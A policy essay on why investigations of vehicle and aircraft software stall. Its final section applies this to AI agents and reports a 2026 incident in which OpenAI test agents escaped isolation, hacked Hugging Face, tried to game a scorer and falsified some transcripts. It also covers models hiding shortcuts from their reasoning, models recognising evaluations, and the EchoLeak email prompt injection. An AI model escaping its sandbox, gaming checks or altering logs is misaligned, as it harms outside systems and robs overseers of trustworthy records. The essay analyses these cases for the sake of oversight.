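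Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in July, according to the latest entry in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, argues in a brief supporting Tesla that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. A maker should not escape liability just because its competitors accept the same risk, but a jury needs some evidence that a better design was practical when the car was built. NHTSA's finding that other makers kept drivers more involved came several years after McGee bought his car.

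Punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved, and a company can behave recklessly and still be the smaller cause of a crash. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver mainly responsible, but Tesla's 33% share of fault measures how much it contributed to the crash, not how badly it behaved. The division of fault is more relevant to the amount of punitive damages, since $200 million is nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

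Tesla's statements mattered even in this trial. Hawkins's *Tesla asks court to toss wrongful death verdict* reports the company's objection that the plaintiffs should not have been allowed to use Elon Musk's past remarks about autonomy. The remarks are relevant to the design, because a maker that encourages drivers to trust a system can expect some of them to stop watching. But the remarks could also make jurors angry enough to punish the company for what it said. If the appeals court orders a new trial without them, the verdict would better show how a jury judges Autopilot's design by itself.

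### Why deception is easier to prove

To prove fraud, prosecutors need to show what the company said, what it knew at the time and that it meant to mislead. They can establish most of that from the company's own emails and test reports. Proving a software defect often requires a failure rate and a fair comparison with other products, and the maker can dispute both with its own experts. When Boeing agreed to plead guilty in 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice described the fraud count as the "most serious readily provable offense".

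The law also leads prosecutors to focus on concealment. The Safety Act enforces the duty to recall defective cars through civil penalties, while its criminal provision covers people who falsify or withhold safety information. For automated vehicles, the Standing General Order strengthens that provision, because a company that must report a crash cannot protect itself by saying nothing. Cruise's silence about the dragging was an offence only because it owed NHTSA a complete report.

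But the sums paid in the federal cases are weak evidence that deception is easy to prove, because Toyota, Boeing and Cruise all settled and no jury tested the charges against them. Forkner's was the only fraud case here to reach a jury, and the government lost. Getting a company to admit that it misled a regulator seems easier than proving that a particular employee intended to.

Deception cases also depend on someone else having found the danger. Toyota's false statements mattered because the pedals did stick, and Boeing's because two aircraft had crashed. A company that is open about a dangerous design does not commit fraud. Tesla told its customers and NHTSA that Autopilot needed an attentive driver. A prosecutor who proved that this was true would still not know whether the system kept drivers attentive.

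## Why investigations of software stall

Prosecutors mostly left the software to safety investigators, whose cases often ran for years or closed without a finding about the code. This suggests that enforcement stalls when it reaches software. The table shows how long each major case took, the cause that investigators or the maker named, and the result as of December 5, 2026.

| Case | Time taken | Stated cause | Outcome |
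|---|---|---|---|
| Audi 5000 | Study published in 1989 | Wrong pedal | Recall to fit a shift lock |
| Toyota throttle | 11 months | Mats, sticking pedals, wrong pedal | Recalls for mats and pedals only |
| Qantas Flight 72 | About 3 years | Flaw in a software filter | Airbus rewrote the filter |
| First Autopilot case | Under 7 months | Inattentive driver | Closed |
| Uber crash in Tempe | 20 months | Distracted operator | Operator convicted, company not charged |
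| 737 MAX (Lion Air inquiry) | 12 months | MCAS and eight other factors | Grounding and redesign |
| Tesla acceleration, 2019 petition | 13 months | Wrong pedal | Denied |
| Tesla acceleration, 2023 petitions | About 36 and 41 months | Driver error | Denied |
| Second Autopilot case | 32 months | Weak checks on drivers | Recall |
| Tesla phantom braking | 52 months | None identified | Closed |
| Honda emergency braking | 57 months so far | None announced | Open |
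| Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility | About 26 months so far | None announced | Open |
| Smart Summon | 15 months | Undetected obstacles | Closed after updates |
| FSD traffic violations | 14 months so far | None announced | Open |
| Waymo and school buses | Under 2 months to recall | Faulty software release | Recall, now under review |

A recall or redesign followed from a finding about the software in only four of these 15 cases: Flight 72, the 737 MAX, the second Autopilot case and Waymo. But famous cases are a biased sample, because most are remembered for deaths or a long dispute. People rarely remember a fault that the maker found and fixed in a week. For example, Tesla decided to recall cars three days after a bad software release in 2021, and NHTSA did not need to investigate.

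Tesla, Waymo and Zoox alone have issued at least seven recalls for software since 2021, and the table includes only two of those recalls. A count of all US recalls in which the maker fixed the defect with software would test the claim better. NHTSA's headline totals, such as the 966 recalls it oversaw in 2019, do not separate software from other remedies.

It is also normal for NHTSA to close an investigation without a recall. Damavandi and Astvansh found that 46% of its investigations ended that way, across all types of suspected fault. Delays are normal too. The Transportation Department Office of Inspector General's audit *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that ODI missed its own deadlines in 33 of 35 sampled investigations. In the 2018–2019 part of the sample, preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days and engineering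 analyses for 1,001.

By that standard, most of the software cases look ordinary. The second Autopilot case spent about 300 days in the first stage and 690 in the second, and the FSD visibility case spent about 520 in the first. The exception is the phantom braking case, which spent nearly 1,600 days in the first stage alone. The software cases do look slow compared with a much larger set for which Damavandi and Astvansh calculated averages of 203 days in the first stage and 539 in the second. But that set contained only closed cases, while 11 of the auditors' 27 cases from 2018 and 2019 were still open. The evidence that software investigations take longer than others is therefore weak.

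### Cases with no defect, or too little harm

The simplest explanation is that investigators often found no problem serious enough to justify enforcement. NHTSA closed cases for low risk long before cars ran on software. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1990), a report by Congress's audit agency, covers 25 investigations in which NHTSA asked the maker for a recall and later dropped the request. NHTSA closed 21 of them because it thought the risk was too small. Most concerned mechanical parts, such as headlight adjusters and hatchback supports. Some of these parts failed gradually and gave the driver warning. In nine cases the maker had already done something about the problem, such as recalling some of the vehicles.

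This explanation fits phantom braking and Smart Summon, where NHTSA found little harm, and the first Tesla petition, where the cars' records showed drivers pressing the accelerator. It fits the first Autopilot case badly, because NHTSA later changed its mind about Tesla's safeguards.

A decision not to act can also be wrong. GAO did not examine whether NHTSA had been right about the 25 cases, and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thought NHTSA had left unsafe vehicles on the road. In 2007, ODI decided not to investigate why airbags had failed to deploy in some GM cars. The ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis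 Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015).

### The X-car case and failures a court can count

The 1975 test of a "significant number of failures" works well for a wheel, which has plainly failed if it breaks, but it worked badly for the brakes on GM's 1980 X-cars. Drivers complained that the rear wheels locked and the car spun, and NHTSA said it had more than 4,000 probable cases. The government sued in 1983, lost after 113 days of trial, and lost again at the D.C. Circuit in 1988.

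Any car can skid, so NHTSA had to show that the X-cars' rear wheels locked prematurely, in conditions where a sound car's wheels would have kept turning. The D.C. Circuit accepted that drivers had skidded but held that they could not judge whether the car had caused the skids. About 82% of the reported skids happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

NHTSA argued that the unusually high number of complaints was evidence that the car was at fault. But it had undermined this evidence by giving television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw. NHTSA had told the test driver not to steer out of the skid or ease off the brakes, and had not told the networks about these instructions. More complaints arrived in the two weeks after the film aired than in the previous three and a half years, and 91% of those in NHTSA's sample mentioned the publicity.

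GM's best evidence came from tests that it and NHTSA ran on 302 X-cars and 528 other cars. The X-cars were no more likely to lock their rear wheels, and none of the tests reproduced the skids that drivers had described. The court did not require NHTSA to explain the fault, but it allowed the trial judge to consider the lack of an explanation.

Many suspected software failures, like skids, may have causes other than a defect in the car. A car may brake hard because its software mistook a shadow for an obstacle or because the hazard was real, and it may surge because of an electronic fault or because the driver pressed the accelerator. Investigators often cannot tell which from a complaint alone. The court cited the earlier example of Ford transmissions that seemed to slip from park into reverse. NHTSA had more than 23,000 reports but settled without a recall, partly because drivers' own actions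 might have been responsible.

The X-car ruling explains NHTSA's caution about Toyota's throttle better than it explains the recent cases. The court called the dispute "highly fact-specific" and declined to say that complaints can never prove a defect. The ruling's immediate effect was also narrow. GAO found that NHTSA had closed three other rear-brake investigations because they resembled the X-car case.

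Modern cars also record much of what X-car drivers could not judge. For example, video can show that the road ahead of a braking Tesla was clear. NHTSA counted 467 relevant Autopilot crashes, but in the phantom braking case it had many failures and no crashes to count.

### The maker's control of the data

Carmakers knew more than NHTSA about their products long before cars kept detailed logs. GAO noted in 1990 that makers had far greater resources and could produce new test results late in an investigation. In 2015 the inspector general found that NHTSA relied on what ODI's director called the "honor system" for makers' quarterly safety data. NHTSA had the power to inspect makers' records but had never used it to check this data. ODI staff said that some companies wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire". One company left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. Around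 the end of 2011, ODI staff asked it about inconsistencies, but NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company reported the omission itself in October 2014.

Tesla's control of the data has clearly slowed the investigation of FSD's traffic violations, in which the company obtained several extensions to search its records. But access to the data does not guarantee an answer. NASA's engineers had unrestricted access to Toyota's source code and still could not rule out a fault. Tesla gave NHTSA more than 25,000 reports of phantom braking, and the case lasted over four years. NHTSA has also caused some of the delays in obtaining data. In April 2021, ODI's leaders agreed to give one manufacturer more time to submit answers due in June, but nobody told the investigator, who did not draft the memo granting the extension until October.

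### Staff and expertise

The GM ignition switch case is the clearest example of missing expertise. In June 2007, GM sent ODI a state trooper's report on a fatal crash that named the switch as a possible reason the airbags had not deployed. Two ODI employees reviewed the report, but neither noted the link. Officials later told auditors they had been unsure when the airbags should deploy. At the time of the 2015 audit, ODI was receiving about 330 complaints a day and setting aside roughly 90% of them at the first screening. Its screeners said they had received little or no training in the subjects they screened.

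Staff in ODI's investigative divisions and two supporting divisions grew from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the office did not open more investigations. It opened an average of 17 preliminary evaluations and four engineering analyses a year from 2018 to 2021, slightly fewer than in 2015 to 2017. The new staff may have brought about recalls without opening formal cases, or the cases may have become harder.

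The auditors found simpler problems too. Investigators had to work across several databases that could not share information, and managers took extra time to word petition denials tactfully. In September 2021 the auditors picked ten of ODI's highest-priority issues. More than eight months later, ODI was still reviewing five of them, including three in the red zone of its risk matrix. Decades earlier, GAO (1983) found that NHTSA had skipped or delayed many of the steps in its own guidelines during the first 15 months of the X-car investigation.

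NHTSA has since become much smaller. It had 805 employees in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Fortune (2025), which also quotes the agency as saying that its early cuts had spared critical positions. Claims Journal's *US Auto Safety Agency Shedding More Than 25% Of Employees* (2025) reports much deeper losses by July, along with Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's statement that his department had cut no safety-critical staff. Burnett, in Automotive World, reports a fall from 772 employees to 555. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports 554 active employees in January 2026 and says Congress provided $23 million less than the reduced budget the administration had requested.

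These cuts have not stopped NHTSA from opening cases. The law firm Sidley counted 28 new investigations from mid-March to the end of November 2025, compared with 21 in the same period of 2024 (*Open for Business*). But opening an investigation is easier than finishing one, and the cuts may cause longer delays later. The phantom braking case was already three years old when the cuts began, so they cannot explain why it had taken that long. The published figures on the cuts cover the whole agency and do not show how many defect investigators left.

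Lack of software expertise was a problem for NHTSA in 2010, when it had to borrow engineers from NASA. It is a less convincing explanation for stalled investigations now, because the agency has recently asked Honda and Tesla the right questions about error rates, braking thresholds and training data.

### Recalls instead of rules

Congress created NHTSA mainly to write safety rules, but by the mid-1980s the agency had largely given this up and turned to recalls instead (Mashaw and Harfst, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*). Mashaw and Harfst attribute the change first to the courts, which had dealt the agency's rules severe defeats while supporting its recalls. Congress also signaled that it favored recalls over rules, and the Reagan administration's deregulation reinforced the move away from writing rules.

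If a federal rule specified how well a driver-assistance system must monitor the driver, investigators would only have to show that a car didn't meet it. There was no such rule, so NHTSA had to build a case against Autopilot from hundreds of crashes.

NHTSA still makes rules, but slowly. It has completed 38 of the 57 that Congress demanded in laws passed in 2012, 2015 and 2021, according to Legis1. By 2022 it had finished only six of the 22 ordered between 2012 and 2015, and all six were late. Some scholars have therefore overstated the argument. The law professor Richard Pierce, whom Coglianese quoted in testimony to the Senate, wrote that the agency had "abandoned almost completely" its efforts to make policy this way.

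GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) defends the existing system as an example of agile governance that can support both safety and innovation. Waymo's recall is good evidence for this view, since the company filed it less than two months after NHTSA opened the case. But the Autopilot recall came more than seven years after Joshua Brown's death, which is evidence against it.

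A maker that agrees to a voluntary recall avoids years of litigation, so voluntary recalls are a poor explanation for delay. But they leave legal questions without a ruling, as happened with NHTSA's theory of foreseeable misuse in the Autopilot case. They can also be hard to challenge later. When the government argued that GM's 1981 and 1983 recalls of some X-cars were inadequate, the D.C. Circuit held that the recalls were "voluntary as a matter of law", because the government had never proved a defect that would oblige GM to carry them out. Tesla could try a similar argument if NHTSA finds its Autopilot remedy inadequate, although Tesla's recall report did describe a defect.

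Informal talks can also fail because the manufacturer does not follow through. ODI once decided not to open an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act soon. When ODI checked four months later, the manufacturer could not recall the discussion and had done nothing. ODI does not require its investigators to keep records of these talks.

Outsiders have little power to make NHTSA open a defect investigation. According to GAO, the D.C. Circuit held in 1988 that courts could not review the agency's refusal of a petition to open one. NHTSA feared that such lawsuits would take engineers and lawyers away from the defects it had chosen to pursue.

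### Blaming the nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people tend to blame accidents involving automation on a human who had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, Elish argues, the human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its maker.

The Tempe case fits this idea best. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, although the NTSB found fault with both. The first Autopilot case also fits, because NHTSA relied on the driver's duty to pay attention.

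But the human is sometimes badly at fault, as the operator in Tempe was. In the pedal cases, the drivers had direct control of the car, so Elish's idea hardly applies. Even when the driver was to blame, changing the car could still help, as Audi's shift lock did by making the same mistake harder to repeat.

Several inquiries also avoided the tendency Elish describes. The NTSB listed the system's design alongside human errors in the Williston crash, as did Indonesia's investigators in the Lion Air crash. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) treats such failures as sociotechnical, meaning that they arise from organisations and people as well as machines. On that view, an investigation that examines only the operator is incomplete, even if the operator deserves the blame.

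### The limits of testing

John Downer, a sociologist who studies aviation safety, argues in *Rational Accidents* that errors can survive even the most rigorous assessment of a complex technology because tests and models never fully match the real world. His *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) applies a related argument to the FAA. Regulators cannot fully judge a technology, so they judge the people who build it instead, which helps explain why the FAA delegates so much work to manufacturers.

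The 737 MAX supports the first argument, because Boeing's simulator tests left out the sensor failure and therefore the alarms that confused the real crews. It supports the second less clearly. Boeing's piecemeal description of MCAS was avoidable, and better supervision could have corrected it without the FAA having to understand everything Boeing knew.

Limits on testing are also a bigger obstacle to clearing a system, as NASA found with Toyota, than to finding a fault. After Flight 72, investigators had a recorded dive to reproduce, so they knew where to look. In the X-car case, testing helped settle the dispute because GM only needed to show that its cars were no worse than others.

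### Who has to prove what

Low harm and pedal errors account for most of the closed Tesla cases, and ODI's procedures account for much of the delay. But regulators could hold Boeing to a much higher standard than Tesla mainly because the burden of proof was different. Boeing had to convince the FAA that its redesign was safe before the MAX could fly again, whereas NHTSA has to prove that a car is defective while people continue to drive it. The uncertainty Downer describes therefore counted against Boeing but usually helps carmakers.

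Learned behaviour and frequent updates can increase that uncertainty. Both complicate the two open FSD investigations, so those investigations are a better test than the older cases of whether enforcement stalls on software. The visibility case already includes a pedestrian's death, so NHTSA could not easily close it on the grounds it used for phantom braking.

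## What the record implies for investigations of AI models and agents

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is built only to drive, and investigators can judge much of what it does against traffic law. A general-purpose AI model performs thousands of different tasks, and nearly all its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Developers also run these models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also got into three outside organisations' systems during testing. Authorities in the United States and Europe are investigating, but none has announced a finding.

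### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside account comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has no legal power to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions the models had and whether the models hid their actions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, and could remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the work.

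Within those limits, the investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, a problem that the test's designers estimate affected 30–40% of the targets. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, a check that OpenAI had not set up.

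This resembles an NTSB crash account in connecting the behaviour to the task and the surroundings. A defect investigator would next ask whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, but the agreement left out these questions. METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced its judgment during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. It is normal for a company to be involved in an investigation, and Uber employees worked alongside the NTSB after the Tempe crash, but Uber could not choose the NTSB's questions.

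OpenAI also investigated itself. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits the security company CrowdStrike with validating key findings. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which the company had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public.

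California and OpenAI disagree about how much evidence the company provided. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Attorney General Bonta's office and published detailed reports. If the allegation is true, a nonprofit with no legal powers saw far more of the evidence than the state obtained by subpoena.

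The claim that OpenAI misled the public follows the pattern of the Toyota and Boeing prosecutions. The nuisance claim goes further, because it challenges the decision to test dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This argument is a weak defence by itself, as it was in the Autopilot cases.

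The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over the risks of ChatGPT. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). Strict liability comes closest to the vehicle cases, because it can make a seller pay for harm from a defective product even if the seller was careful. It suits a chatbot with millions of users better than a research prototype that was never sold.

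### The FTC and the European Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. One unnamed person told Axios that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives twelve days after sending the demands. Because the FTC is looking for harm to consumers, it may learn more about what the companies promised than about why the agents behaved as they did.

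The European Commission has a more specific law, the AI Act. Since August 2, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office thought these insufficient and sent formal requests. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

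The companies' best legal argument may be that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI describes the main model in the Hugging Face attack as an internal prototype that it never intended to release. But METR attributed about 5% of the agents to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, so the exemption may not cover the whole incident. The Commission could also argue that a company that lets a test reach other people's systems has failed to assess its risks properly.

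Staffing could slow the Commission down. When these powers took effect, the unit that holds them had 36 people, according to The Next Web. NHTSA's defect office has had more than twice as many people and still missed most of its deadlines.

### Which incidents developers must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order can use simple triggers for crash reports because a death, an airbag deployment or a vehicle tow is easy to recognise. AI laws have to define an incident without such obvious signs.

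The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It defines these incidents as events that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary EU code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

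California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights and this leads to death or injury.
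- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets this threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, so only the fourth category could clearly apply. Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but OpenAI could dispute whether that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law may therefore not have required a report of the attack, even though it was meant to cover loss of control and this is the best-known case.

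A better trigger would be any unauthorised access by an agent to a system outside the developer's control, whether or not it caused damage. Like the crash order, this would let regulators see the minor cases that come before a serious one. They would also need to know how many agents the developer had run, because 80 losses of control in a thousand tests is a far higher rate than 80 in ten million.

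Even under a reporting duty, a company can report only the incidents it notices. In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it had identified its own agents as the source of an intrusion only after Hugging Face detected it and told the FBI (letter published by Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Companies hacked by an AI agent should therefore also have somewhere to report the attack, as car owners can complain to NHTSA.

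### Logs that agents can alter

In some ways AI developers have better records than carmakers. Their servers can store everything an agent read, wrote and did, including its written reasoning. Investigators of unintended acceleration had to infer a driver's intentions from pedal sensor data, while METR could read the reason an agent gave for joining the attack.

But a model can leave important information out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. The number of shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An explicit plan to cheat is therefore useful evidence, but the absence of one proves little. Investigators also need to know how the developer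 trained the model, but OpenAI redacted some of that information from METR's report.

METR estimated that the agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, though more skilful tampering might have escaped its search. The agents were researching how to deceive whoever read the log, unlike a faulty sensor, which can corrupt a car's log by accident.

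Other gaps had ordinary causes. Many transcripts were missing a little activity because the agents' computing environments had reset. On July 6, before the main attack, OpenAI replaced the software server that agents had been using to exchange messages, which erased their earlier messages. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so METR had to reconstruct the timing.

Comparing separate records can reveal some of these problems, as it did with Tesla's logs. METR took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Hugging Face's records were an even better check because OpenAI did not control them. Both those records and the transcripts showed that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July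 13.

Investigators may also have more evidence than they can read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each had been only a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work. METR's investigators relied on AI agents instead, and these made serious mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

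These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. Future investigators should have a model from another developer repeat at least some of the work, and should check a random sample by hand.

### Rerunning a model

A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so investigators could give it the same instructions thousands of times and change one detail at a time. This is harder with an old car crash, because an engineer cannot exactly recreate the wet road and worn tyres. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could test whether the agents still attacked when every task was solvable, or when the agents could not contact each other.

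A rerun may not reproduce the same behaviour, because models usually generate text partly at random. Investigators may therefore need thousands of runs to see a rare failure again. They would also have to rebuild the environment, which in July included hundreds of other agents and a shared server. An agent tested alone might have done nothing unusual.

METR could not attempt this with the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. That was a sensible precaution after an escape, but it left outsiders dependent on the transcripts. A secure facility where investigators could run a withdrawn model would solve much of this problem.

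It would not solve the problem of models recognising a test. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Volkswagen's diesels behaved differently in emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to, but a language model could learn to behave differently under test through training, without anyone intending it.

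The 96% figure does not show that the model was hiding anything, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. But the figure makes good behaviour in a rerun less reassuring. It also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret, since a model might do something in a suspected test that it would not do if it expected real consequences. The best response is to build reruns from real records of ordinary work and check whether the results match what the model does in normal use.

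### Withdrawing and retraining

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone within minutes, much as a robotaxi company can stop its fleet. It cannot do this if it has published the model's weights, because other people will have copies it cannot recall.

Repairing a model is harder than withdrawing it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models on cases similar to a test they had failed improved their scores on that test, but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. Retraining can therefore carry over to new situations, but a developer cannot assume that it has. Investigators should judge the repair on situations the developer had not seen in advance.

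Investigators can have more confidence in safeguards outside the model. After the July attack, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests more strictly, tightening internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua. A working barrier between a test and the internet protects people whatever the model tries to do, much as the Therac-25's added circuit could stop an overdose whatever the software did. An engineer can also inspect and attack the barrier directly. But the agents got past OpenAI's earlier barrier, so an outsider should test the new one. METR's agreement did not include that work.

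### Should AI have its own accident board?

Critics of METR's terms have called for a neutral investigator with the NTSB's access and editorial independence. Companies would have to let the investigator in after a sufficiently serious incident. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued for a similar body, a National Algorithms Safety Board, since before the current models existed.

The evidence from 2026 supports the idea of an investigation board. METR got good evidence but could not choose its questions. California has that freedom but says it got little evidence. A board could have the power to demand records while staying out of liability disputes. If courts kept its conclusions out of damages trials, as they do with the NTSB's, companies would have less reason to withhold information. Victims could still sue using the underlying facts.

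The government would struggle to hire enough experts, but a board could hire groups such as METR, much as NHTSA borrowed NASA's engineers for the Toyota study. Companies also have legitimate secrets, and attackers could learn from a public report how to repeat a hack. The board could publish its conclusions and keep technical details confidential, provided that the board, not the company, decided what to withhold.

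A more serious concern is that a model may be replaced before an investigation of it ends. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its Tempe investigation, and an AI developer may replace its models several times in that period. Findings about a company's testing and monitoring would stay relevant longer than findings about one model. The board could also issue urgent recommendations before its final report, as the NTSB did over the 737 MAX. But it would need a regulator willing to act on its recommendations, since a company can leave them unanswered, as Tesla did with the NTSB's.

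The proposal is worth adopting if the board investigates only a few serious incidents a year. A board that had to examine every loss of control would soon have a backlog like NHTSA's.

### Mandatory log retention

No board could do much without records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what developers should keep. They divide the causes of an incident into three groups: the system's design and training, the circumstances in which the agent was working, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They then identify the evidence needed to test each one:

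- **Activity logs:** everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including written reasoning, with times and version numbers.
- **System records:** training methods, changes between versions, and the settings needed for a rerun.
- **Tool records:** what the agent could use, how it got access, what it did and what errors occurred.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by hiding instructions in an email. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These faults might need different repairs, and the logs could help tell them apart.

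Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a standard period, which they do not specify, and for longer if an agent does risky work or an investigation begins. They noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. Thirty days would have been too short for the Hugging Face investigation, because METR received its fullest set of transcripts in mid-August, more than 30 days after the attack. OpenAI had kept them. The 15 attorneys general had warned OpenAI on August 3 that destroying evidence could lead to court sanctions, but the warning could not have preserved records that had already been deleted.

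Privacy is the best argument against a general retention rule. An agent that manages someone's email may see medical results, bank details and messages from people who never agreed to any logging, and a large store of these records would attract hackers. Storage also costs money. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that uncertainty about liability may discourage companies from documenting incidents at all. A retention law would help with the liability problem, since a company could no longer protect itself by keeping nothing.

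The privacy objection is much weaker for internal tests, which need not involve customer data. Lawmakers could start by requiring developers to keep complete logs of those tests for at least a year, in storage that the agents cannot reach. For customers' agents, they could require long retention only for high-risk uses and let the company delete other logs sooner.

### Where the comparison with cars and aircraft fails

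Vehicle law counts failures that occur in normal operation, such as a wheel breaking or a car running a red light. A general-purpose model has no comparable definition of normal use. Customers give it their own instructions and connect it to their own tools, so the developer may not know what a particular agent was supposed to do. Investigators can avoid some of this difficulty by relying on outside rules, as NHTSA does with traffic law. For example, hacking into another company's servers is wrong whatever the agent's instructions were.

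Failures of AI agents are also harder to count. Broken wheels on 100 trucks are usually separate events, but the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model and influenced each other through the message board. Counting them as 700 independent failures would exaggerate the evidence, but counting them as one would hide how many agents took part.

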